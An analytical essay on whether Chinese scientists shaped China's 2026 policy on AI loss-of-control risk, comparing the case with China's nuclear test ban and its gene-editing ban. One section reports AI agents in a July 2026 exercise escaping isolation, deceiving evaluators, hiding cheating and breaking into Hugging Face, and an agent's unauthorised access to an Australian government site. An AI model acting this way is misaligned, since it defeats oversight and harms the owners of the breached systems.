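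Loss of control is not on the list. In five of the six cases, the danger comes from people who use AI or withhold it. In the sixth, social governance, the systems themselves may be at fault, but the examples are bias and unclear responsibility, not machines that resist their operators. Chen also discusses open-source agents, nicknamed "lobsters" in China, which became hugely popular in early 2026. He worries that an outsider could remotely take over the permissions users give them, which is a different risk from an agent taking permissions for itself.

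Thorbecke pointed out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen does not mention human extinction and puts social stability first. Halter's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's Great Fear of AI", 2026) concludes more broadly that the Party worries mainly about what AI could do to its political control.

Chen's essay is good evidence of what his ministry, whose job is to catch spies and subversives, fears, but other agencies may not share those fears. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau director at the CAC, had given reporters a different list of risks, according to TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("CAC: AI Currently Faces Five Main Kinds of Safety Risk"). Wang's second risk was that leaps in model ability were overturning traditional approaches to safety and that "extreme risks of loss of control" (极端失控风险) were appearing.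 The other four were technical weaknesses, fast-changing applications, misuse and foreign technological dominance. The CAC gave both officials a platform within two weeks.

A minister far outranks a deputy bureau director, though, so Chen's omission has some political meaning. According to Halter, Chen borrowed language from Xi's July speech in Shanghai, in which Xi asked for measures to prevent loss of control. A senior official could evidently echo the speech two months later without feeling obliged to repeat that request.

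Chen's remedies might serve the scientists' purposes anyway. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants a supervision platform to monitor risks and issue early warnings, stronger security reviews, and faster progress on laws covering AI research and development as well as its use. Such laws could apply to a model during training, which the CAC's rules on chatbots do not. But Chen also wants more research on chips and basic software, and he did not suggest that security reviews should delay a Chinese model because of what it can do on its own.

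### What Xi and Trump agreed

Xi raised human control of AI with Trump twice that autumn. At the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The White House said the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

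Xi didn't use the new term when he and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at least in Xinhua's official account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump"). In his one sentence on AI, he said that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI *anquan* risks, and always keep AI under human control. It came at the end of his remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud.

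In the same account, Trump proposes closer cooperation on "agricultural products, energy, superintelligence" (农产品、能源、超级智能). Trump's officials use the word for AI in general, so neither leader was promising to build what Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin want to prohibit. But anyone in China who now proposes to ban 超级智能 has to explain that they aren't using the word as Trump does.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches in Shenzhen and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported the most specific result on his return. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's account does not mention this,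 and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

Bessent's version limits what armies may do with AI, as Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons did. Nothing in the result matches any of the five Beijing red lines, and neither leader agreed to slow down. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

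### What Xue Lan and Zeng Yi were saying

Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, two of the best-connected signatories, spoke in Chinese media during these months about loss of control over AI, but neither asked for a pause.

Xue went furthest in August, in a television conversation with the editor of the business news outlet Yicai. His main worry, according to Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住"刹车"？* (2026) ("AI Is Racing Ahead: How Do We Hit the Brakes?"), was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself without human help. He said the danger would be uncontrollable past some critical line. He suggested technical red lines similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules, though he thought AI harder to handle because people know what a nuclear weapon does. The programme also mentioned the 2024 *Science* paper he had signed.

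Yicai then says that this consensus is "being transmitted to the policy level" (正在向政策层面传导). Few Chinese texts claim so plainly that the scientists' warnings are affecting policy. Yicai's evidence is that China and the United States agreed, during Trump's visit in May, to talk about AI, but the two governments could have agreed to that for many reasons other than the scientists' warnings.

By October Xue sounded much more like an official. In *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026) ("The Current State and Opportunities of Global AI Governance"), published by Shandong's state broadcaster, he mentioned that Amodei feared losing control of frontier models and wanted companies to "pause", but he put the word in quotation marks and did not support the demand. He credited Xi with a systematic plan. He argued that China was filling a gap by offering safety governance when others were offering less, and he called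 this "strategic timing" a key to its wide acceptance abroad.

Xue did put some of the scientists' agenda into the article. He proposed that the World AI Cooperation Organisation, founded in Shanghai in July 2026, begin with working groups on AI-designed weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control. The first two correspond to Beijing red lines, and the third covers much of the rest. But he framed them as topics for cooperation, with shared safety tests as the main tool, and did not call for banning any system.

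Zeng, now a professor at Renmin University, appeared at length in CCTV News' *面对AI"越界" 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) ("As AI 'Crosses the Line', How Can Countries Guard the Boundary Together?") on 27 September. He said current supervision was "not very adequate" and company self-regulation would certainly not be enough. He wanted neutral testing bodies between government and industry to find problems companies had missed and give officials an objective picture. He also thought the US–China talks on AI should go beyond trade, where the two governments had placed them, and called for a more systematic channel.

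He directed his criticism mainly at the United States, where the recent accidents had happened. He also said that AI remains within human control if people take precautions, which is more reassuring than his 2023 warning to the UN about extinction.

Part of the agreement between scientists and the state may therefore come from what the scientists say to Chinese audiences. In state media interviews, they ask for tests, neutral auditors and international cooperation, all of which officials can accept. These interviews and Xi's speeches give little indication that two of Xue's closest colleagues had called for a prohibition.

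### Five explanations and what each would lead one to expect

The state has nevertheless paid more attention to loss of control since 2023, and especially since the summer of 2026. The table lists five possible reasons and what the record should show if each were the main one.

| Main cause | Timing | Wording | Whom officials consult | When safety costs growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scientists persuaded the state | Official texts follow the scientists' statements | Ideas peculiar to the statements, such as safety cases | The signatories | The state accepts some delay or expense |
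| The state wants a place in international rule-making | Texts cluster around summits | Safety alongside complaints about exclusion | Diplomats, and scholars with foreign contacts | Promises abroad, few duties at home |
| The Party fears for its political control | Rules follow new ways to reach the public | Rumours, ideology, hostile people | The internet regulator and security services | The state pays to control content, not to prevent runaway AI |
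| Foreign incidents and models alarmed it | Texts follow incidents within months | Named models and specific misbehaviour | Technical agencies | Narrow measures against whatever went wrong |
| Scientists and officials followed the same foreign debate | Both take up an idea at about the same time | Terms from English-language research | Nobody in particular | No clear expectation |

More than one of these can be true, and different agencies may have had different reasons.

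### Timing, and the intrusion of July 2026

The event that most changed the discussion in 2026 was a cybersecurity exercise that the American company OpenAI ran in July with AI agents that were supposed to stay in separate, closed environments. According to CCTV's summary of a UN report, the agents broke through the separation and began to communicate, deceived the evaluators, tried to hide their cheating, and then broke into the systems of the model library Hugging Face. No human told them to do any of this. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told CCTV News that Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it and had great trouble defending itself.

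In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed a second case, in which an OpenAI agent had entered a government health insurance statistics site without authorisation in June and opened files that were not public. OpenAI notified Australia only on 10 September, by emailing a public address.

Chinese officials' language became more concrete soon after July. Wang said on 1 September that extreme risks of loss of control were appearing. Two weeks later TC260 described models that break out of test environments. It recommended giving every agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and requiring human approval of critical decisions. One would expect such specific precautions after an accident. In November *Qiushi* published the claim that frontier models "already" show signs of escaping human constraint.

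The scientists at the Shanghai dialogue had made much the same argument in July 2025, based on laboratory evidence. *Qiushi* printed it only 16 months later, after a real break-in, which suggests that the incidents persuaded its editors more than the scientists' statement had.

But incidents cannot explain how the subject got onto the agenda. In 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, and in January 2026 Xi spoke of losing control of future technologies. Speechwriters had presumably drafted most of his 17 July speech in Shanghai before Beijing learned of the OpenAI intrusion, and they may not have known about it at all.

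The release dates of the safety framework are weak evidence of what prompted each version, because TC260 releases one every September. Version 2.0, which added the principle of preventing loss of control, came out two months after the Shanghai dialogue, and version 3.0 came out two months after the OpenAI intrusion. The annual schedule would produce the same gaps whether or not the dialogue influenced version 2.0 or alarm at the intrusion shaped version 3.0.

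The timing also fits a diplomatic explanation quite well. Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative shortly before the Bletchley summit, CnAISDA launched at the Paris summit, and the *Qiushi* warning appeared three days before Xi met Trump. Xi made his remark about loss of control at the Shanghai conference where China launched its new international organisation. The Third Plenum decision is the main exception, since the Central Committee was giving orders to officials at home.

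The foreign debate also reaches China quickly, so officials in Beijing can learn of it without hearing about it from Chinese scientists. On 8 September Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Global Times relayed the story, and a Party newspaper's website carried it by the morning of 10 September, according to the translations in Cowhig (2026), *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

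### Wording

Official texts differ on where the danger comes from, which helps to distinguish fear of losing political control from the other explanations. A Party that fears for its rule would worry mostly about hostile people and foreign governments, and most of the risks in Chen's essay come from them. Wang and framework 3.0 describe danger from the models themselves. Fear of losing political control therefore explains Chen's essay well but the framework poorly, at least its passages on deception and shutdown.

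Evidence for the diplomatic explanation is easy to find in the wording. Xi, Chen, Wang, Qing Yuan and framework 3.0 all combine safety with complaints about foreign controls or technological dominance. Xue openly defends the combination, writing that China should warn of risk and also oppose the overuse of "national security" as a pretext for blockade. But officials who sincerely feared runaway AI would also resent export controls, so the complaints don't show that the concern about safety is insincere.

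If the IDAIS scientists had persuaded officials, state policy should show more of their distinctive ideas. Their statements contain several that were unusual at the time: five specific red lines, safety cases, and spending a third of AI research budgets on safety. None of these appears as a requirement in the Party decisions, leaders' speeches and ministry rules of the period. The ideas officials did adopt, such as warnings about deception and self-copying, had long been common in foreign research.

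The most important exception is "always under human control", a phrase that Xi shares with the 2021 norms written by Xue's committee. The wording matches too closely for coincidence to be likely, and the committee wrote it before ChatGPT made fears of losing control of AI common. It is the best textual evidence that a future signatory influenced what Xi says. But it shows the influence of an official adviser working through a ministry, well before any of the red lines.

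### Whom officials consult

Records of who was consulted favour the diplomatic explanation. The state gave the signatories a leading role in the association that represents China abroad, but apparently none in its known negotiations with the United States. He Lifeng, who has led the Chinese side in those talks, sat beside Xi in Shenzhen. The scientists known to have lectured the Politburo on AI did not sign any IDAIS statement. The named drafters of framework 3.0 were the regulator's technical bodies, which fits the idea that incidents alarmed the technical agencies.

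Three of the four experts on CCTV's programme about the OpenAI intrusion are signatories or work with them: Zeng himself; Xiao Qian, the deputy head of Xue's institute; and Sun Chenghao of Fu Ying's centre. The fourth, Liu Dian, is from outside this group. Xiao complained that safety may receive less than 10% of total investment in AI, and blamed the belief that every country must win a race. Yoshua Bengio, who convened the first IDAIS meeting with Yao, co-chairs the UN panel that wrote the report on the incident.

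State television thus relied on the signatories' circle to explain a foreign accident to the public, which probably gave the circle a modest influence. Zeng told viewers that the agent had meant no harm and had learned unacceptable methods from human data, a problem that Chinese developers share. Without that explanation, viewers could have taken the intrusion only as proof of American carelessness.

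Confidential reports could overturn this comparison, because the public record would look the same whether or not Yao or Xue had sent the leadership a confidential paper on loss of control.

### When safety costs growth

A state that is convinced of a danger should eventually give something up to avoid it. China has done this for political content by requiring chatbots to be registered and tested, but there are only recommendations on the loss of human control over AI. This difference is the strongest evidence that fear of losing political control explains the binding rules, though it does not show what explains the speeches.

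The leadership's economic plans also give it a reason not to make developers prove their models safe before release. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, discusses Chen's fears alongside the "AI Plus" initiative, the State Council's 2025 strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government and research. The initiative promotes automated research and development, among other things, and a requirement to prove safety first would slow at least part of that plan.

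There are two reasons for caution. The state may not yet have faced a clear choice, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory's first tests found no Chinese model that crossed the lab's own red lines. And with the United States restricting chips, China's refusal to slow down may reflect fear of falling further behind rather than a belief that the danger is small. American leaders have heard the same warnings from their own scientists and made a similar choice. The Chinese state may soon face a harder choice. Thorbecke argued on 1 December that safety was becoming difficult for China's AI industry to treat as a minor issue.

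### The best case for influence and the best case against

Singer and colleagues' Carnegie Endowment study of CnAISDA makes the strongest case that the scientists mattered. It traces Chinese concern about AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. According to the study, invitations to Bletchley and signatures on the extinction statement made AI safety legitimate in China as a possible policy priority, though one below economic growth. Scholars who already had officials' attention could then use that legitimacy to build an institution.

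CnAISDA's focus is hard to explain by diplomacy alone. According to their study, many of the newer safety institutes abroad deal with a wide range of harms, while CnAISDA returned to the catastrophic risks for which Britain and the United States founded the earliest ones. If the government had wanted only to take part in international discussions, an association with a blander focus would have been enough. The state seems to have let the people who built CnAISDA choose its subject.

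Analysts who stress Party control and development can reasonably reply that the Party gives up nothing by letting scientists discuss catastrophe abroad. CnAISDA cannot compel companies to act, and the security minister left the scientists' main fear out of his list of concerns. Singer and colleagues concede much of this, writing that CnAISDA had yet to turn its international role into substantive safety policies at home and that the state's priority was growth.

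They answer that influence takes longer and works through individual experts. CnAISDA raised the standing of particular experts, who then take part in debates over regulation, and it could later lead to a domestic system for monitoring catastrophic risk. Xi's words in Shanghai and framework 3.0, both from the following year, fit that account. But almost any future official action on AI safety would fit it too, so the claim is difficult to disprove.

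A stronger argument for the sceptics than the one about cost is that a Party preoccupied with control has every reason to dislike a technology that nobody controls. *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, a comment on Chen's essay by Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, argues that China has its own reasons for stronger AI governance. On this view, the leaders would soon have reached the same conclusion out of self-interest if Yao and Xue had not told them.

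Chen's list is a problem for that argument. If the instinct for political control naturally led to a fear of runaway AI, the minister of state security should have been among the first to express it, but he wrote about rumours, spies and hackers. Someone had to introduce the idea that AI itself might be the adversary. Wang's colleagues at the CAC had accepted it by September 2026, and they could have learned it from Chinese scientists, American researchers or the news about OpenAI. The public record isn't enough to separate these sources, because Zeng and Yao take part in both the Chinese and foreign debates, and Zeng explained the OpenAI news on state television. An internal report with a leader's instruction on it, or testimony from someone who drafted the rules, could settle the question.

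## Two earlier cases: nuclear testing and human gene editing

Two older cases with known outcomes help show how much influence Chinese scientists can have on binding limits. China stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996, eight years after its weapons scientists began talks with American ones. In 2020 it made implanting gene-edited human embryos a crime, two years after a Chinese researcher announced the birth of edited babies. Some Chinese scientists favoured restraint in both cases, but the weapons scientists also pressed for more tests while they still could.

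### Bomb-makers take up arms control

The Beijing signatories compared their task to the scientific cooperation that helped avert nuclear war. Chinese scientists took little part in that cooperation for most of the Cold War. The Communist Party cut off most contact with Western science after 1949, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), and Chinese nuclear scientists dealt mainly with the Soviet bloc until China and the Soviet Union fell out.

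Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the Chinese bomb project, was at first hostile to arms control. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. When Premier Zhou Enlai asked him for a report on the treaty, Zhu called it a "big scam" meant to keep China from getting the bomb. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) describes how he came to lead China's arms-control scientists. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping, under international pressure, overruled the heads of the weapons programme and gave up testing in the atmosphere. Zhu and his colleagues concluded that foreign politics could suddenly limit their work, and they expected the Americans to propose a ban on all tests next, so they needed to understand arms control.

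Their chance came through Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist who was advising China on a particle collider and chaired the arms-control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. On 23 May 1988 he met about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts in Beijing, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine at the meeting, but none of the Chinese participants openly questioned their own country's policy. One said that China would prefer a quota of tests for each country to a complete ban, because it needed tests to check that its weapons were reliable.

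Zhu needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, to open the dialogue. He did not attend the first formal meeting that October, but the Chinese participants reported to him every night, and he suggested what to ask and what opinions to express. The talks still dealt with technical questions. Hu Side, a weapons scientist, argued that a ban on explosions above 10 kilotons would have little military significance, because the first stage of a hydrogen bomb usually yields less than that.

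Hu also helped organise a larger seminar in Beijing in 1988. Chinese participants told the Italian-based disarmament school ISODARCO that, as far as they knew, natural and social scientists in China had never met in such numbers to discuss these problems. In 1991 Zhu became chairman of a new Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, whose members all worked for the government. At a meeting in California that year, he said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. He also helped make arms-control physics a field with its own students.

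### More tests before the ban

Zhu's group clearly influenced policy, but away from restraint. Wang writes that in 1986 the weapons scientists persuaded the government to speed up underground testing before a ban could stop it. They did so again after the United States proposed a comprehensive ban in 1992. The tests helped China perfect a neutron bomb and smaller warheads.

China promised in October 1993 to help conclude a treaty by 1996, according to Stanford CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*. The talks began in Geneva three months later. The Acronym Institute (1996), which followed the talks, reported that China helped delay the treaty because it wanted to keep testing. Western weapons specialists said much the same at the time. Bellamy, a defence correspondent, wrote in 1995 that China was using its last opportunity to test before a total ban.

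Gill and Medeiros give the fullest account of the decision in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000). They counted six Chinese tests from June 1994 to July 1996, more than double the usual rate. The weapons laboratories and much of the military argued that China was "not technically ready" to stop. The leadership sided with the foreign ministry, which argued that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake and that a treaty would also restrain the other nuclear powers.

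Not all the experts took the laboratories' side. Zou Yunhua, a military officer and Zhu's assistant, wrote in 1994 that a comprehensive ban was inevitable, and she served on the delegation in Geneva. But if a ban was inevitable, that was a reason to prepare for it, which the laboratories were also doing.

China carried out its last announced nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium within hours. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 24 September and was the second country to do so, after the United States, as the Chinese foreign ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes.

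### Learning or adaptation

The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston posed the main scholarly question in his 1996 article "Learning versus Adaptation", which asked whether China's new interest in arms control came from learning or adaptation. A state learns when its leaders change their beliefs about what makes them secure, and adapts when they keep those beliefs but change their tactics because circumstances have changed. Johnston thought adaptation explained most of China's new interest.

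Gill and Medeiros largely support him. They write that international pressure and a fierce internal debate drove the decision, and that China's leaders justified it by national interest rather than any new faith in cooperative security. The burst of testing fits this view well, because leaders who had come to believe that more tests would not make China safer would have had little reason to hurry.

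Economic pressure was only one factor. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995 but left its much larger loans in place, and China tested three more times. The bigger change was in China's isolation. After France finished testing in January 1996, China was the only country still testing, and most developing countries, which it claimed to speak for, wanted it to stop. Johnston later gave more weight to such influences in *Social States*, which uses the test ban as one of its cases in examining whether international institutions can change a state's behaviour through imitation, persuasion or the wish for approval. A government that wants approval may make a real sacrifice without having changed its mind about security.

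The American scientists thought the dialogue had more influence. Richard Garwin, who took part in it for decades, counted China's signature among its achievements. Panofsky thought the talks had probably helped to persuade China to give up "peaceful nuclear explosions", meaning the use of nuclear devices for civil engineering. He Zuoxiu, one of the Chinese physicists who had argued with Panofsky, did change his mind, but said it was because of radioactive pollution. Years later, Chinese negotiators in Geneva were still asking for an exception for such explosions. They dropped their main objections only in June 1996, shortly after China announced that it had one test left to do, so the change looks more like bargaining than conviction.

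The two explanations, learning and adaptation, partly overlap. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, found that American diplomacy both pushed China towards its commitments and helped to create the Chinese specialists who could carry them out. Some of these specialists probably learned. The state mostly adapted, and could do so competently because these specialists understood verification.

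Even this success is incomplete, because China has not ratified the treaty, which cannot enter into force until 44 named countries do so. Alam and Singh (2026) report that in February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020. China rejects the accusation. Weitz puts the estimated yield at the equivalent of about five tons of conventional explosive and notes that experts found the incident technically difficult to evaluate.

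### The edited babies

The second case began on 25 November 2018, when news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited human embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born from them. He had made changes that the girls could pass on to their descendants, although safer ways to prevent infection already existed. A third edited child was born the following year.

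Chinese scientists responded within a day. In an open letter on 26 November, 122 of them called the experiment "crazy" and said Pandora's box was open but there might still be time to close it. They asked for an investigation and rapid legislation. They also complained that the experiment had damaged the reputation of Chinese science, so their interest in restraint was professional as well as ethical.

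The letter can hardly have caused the first official response, since the National Health Commission ordered an investigation the same day. On 29 November a vice minister of science and technology called the work illegal and said his ministry had ordered those involved to stop. The longer legal response went as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2019 | The health commission publishes draft rules that would require national approval for high-risk techniques such as gene editing |
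| 30 December 2019 | A Shenzhen court sentences He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally |
| 28 May 2020 | The legislature passes a Civil Code whose Article 1009 says that research on human genes and embryos must not endanger health or violate ethics |
| 26 December 2020 | The legislature amends the Criminal Law to prohibit implanting gene-edited or cloned human embryos, with up to seven years in prison |
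| 1 March 2021 | The criminal provision takes effect |

The state therefore took 25 months to pass a criminal ban. The State Council did not issue a detailed regulation on clinical research with new biomedical techniques until September 2025, and it took effect in May 2026.

Experts had asked for restraint well before the scandal. In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted an international summit in Washington whose organisers said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions. China's health ministry had already forbidden genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction in 2003, but its rule carried no criminal penalty of its own, so prosecutors had to charge He with practising medicine without a licence. The births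 in 2018 gave legislators a reason to spend time on the subject.

China also gave up little by imposing the ban. No legal industry sold edited babies, and laboratories could continue to edit embryos for research and develop treatments that made no heritable changes. Because He Jiankui had used widely available tools and a forged ethics approval, officials couldn't rely on controlling the technology, but they could threaten to punish anyone who implanted an edited embryo.

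### Which conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Nuclear testing | Edited embryos | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of restraint | High for the weapons programme, almost none for business | Low | High for business, the economy and possibly the military |
| Who has the knowledge | State weapons laboratories | Universities and fertility clinics | Mostly companies |
| Shock beforehand | No accident, but growing isolation | Births in China | A foreign break-in in July 2026 |
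| What other countries were doing | The other declared nuclear powers had stopped | Many already prohibited it | The leading countries are still racing |
| Time to act | Eight years from the first talks to signature | 25 months from the announcement to a criminal law | No binding red line 45 months after the pause letter |

AI differs from nuclear testing most in its commercial value. Nuclear tests earned no export revenue, whereas the State Council wants AI used throughout the economy. Missile exports did earn money, so they are a better guide to how the state behaves when restraint would mean losing revenue. Gill and Medeiros describe China's sale of about 35 medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988. By one account, the foreign ministry wanted changes to limit the diplomatic damage, but senior officials overruled it because they feared losing a lucrative deal. Medeiros found that American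 pressure achieved far less on missile exports than on nuclear exports.

Commercial interests did not always prevail. In 1997 China promised to stop selling anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran, although some of the manufacturers objected to the lost revenue. In return, it gained better relations with Washington. Today the United States is restricting China's access to chips and has offered no comparable reward for slowing AI development.

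Some red lines would also require giving up more than others. Few customers would miss a chatbot's help with nerve agents or a model that copies itself onto other people's servers, so a ban on releasing such systems could resemble the narrow ban on implanting embryos. The lines on cyberattack and self-improvement would require a larger sacrifice, because companies want AI that can find software flaws and do research. The prohibition on superintelligence would require the largest sacrifice and has no close precedent in nuclear testing or gene editing.

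The AI scientists are also in a weaker position than Zhu was. He helped run the programme that a test ban would restrict, so the military could not easily dismiss his opinion, and the state could stop testing by giving an order to its own laboratories. Yao trains many of China's best computer scientists but does not run a leading developer. Zhu's closest counterparts would be the people in charge of models at DeepSeek or Alibaba, who are not among the signatories. University researchers can at least test models whose weights are public, as the Fudan team did.

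Experts also agree less about AI than they did about He Jiankui's gene editing. Hardly any prominent Chinese scientist defended him, whereas respected AI researchers disagree about whether loss of control is a serious danger and how soon it could happen.

There has now been a shock, but an American company was responsible for it. He Jiankui's experiment embarrassed China, and legislators could repair some of the damage by prohibiting what he had done, whereas the OpenAI intrusion left them less to repair. A Chinese model breaking into a foreign hospital would be a much closer parallel. Still, it is too early to treat the lack of a law as a refusal. If the legislature took as long from July 2026 as it did on gene editing, it would pass a criminal provision in August 2028, before the Third Plenum's 2029 deadline for its reforms.

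China also cannot assume that its rivals in AI have already stopped. Even the halt in nuclear testing is fragile, because Donald Trump ordered American testing to resume in October 2025, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026). Other countries can usually detect a sizeable nuclear explosion from far away because it shakes the ground. Nobody has an equally reliable way to detect from abroad that a laboratory is training a dangerous model.

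Before 1996, the weapons scientists expected a test ban and used the remaining time to test more, which is a warning to anyone who wants a treaty on AI. Developers who expected a binding limit on training would have the same reason to hurry, especially if the negotiations were slow and had a published deadline.
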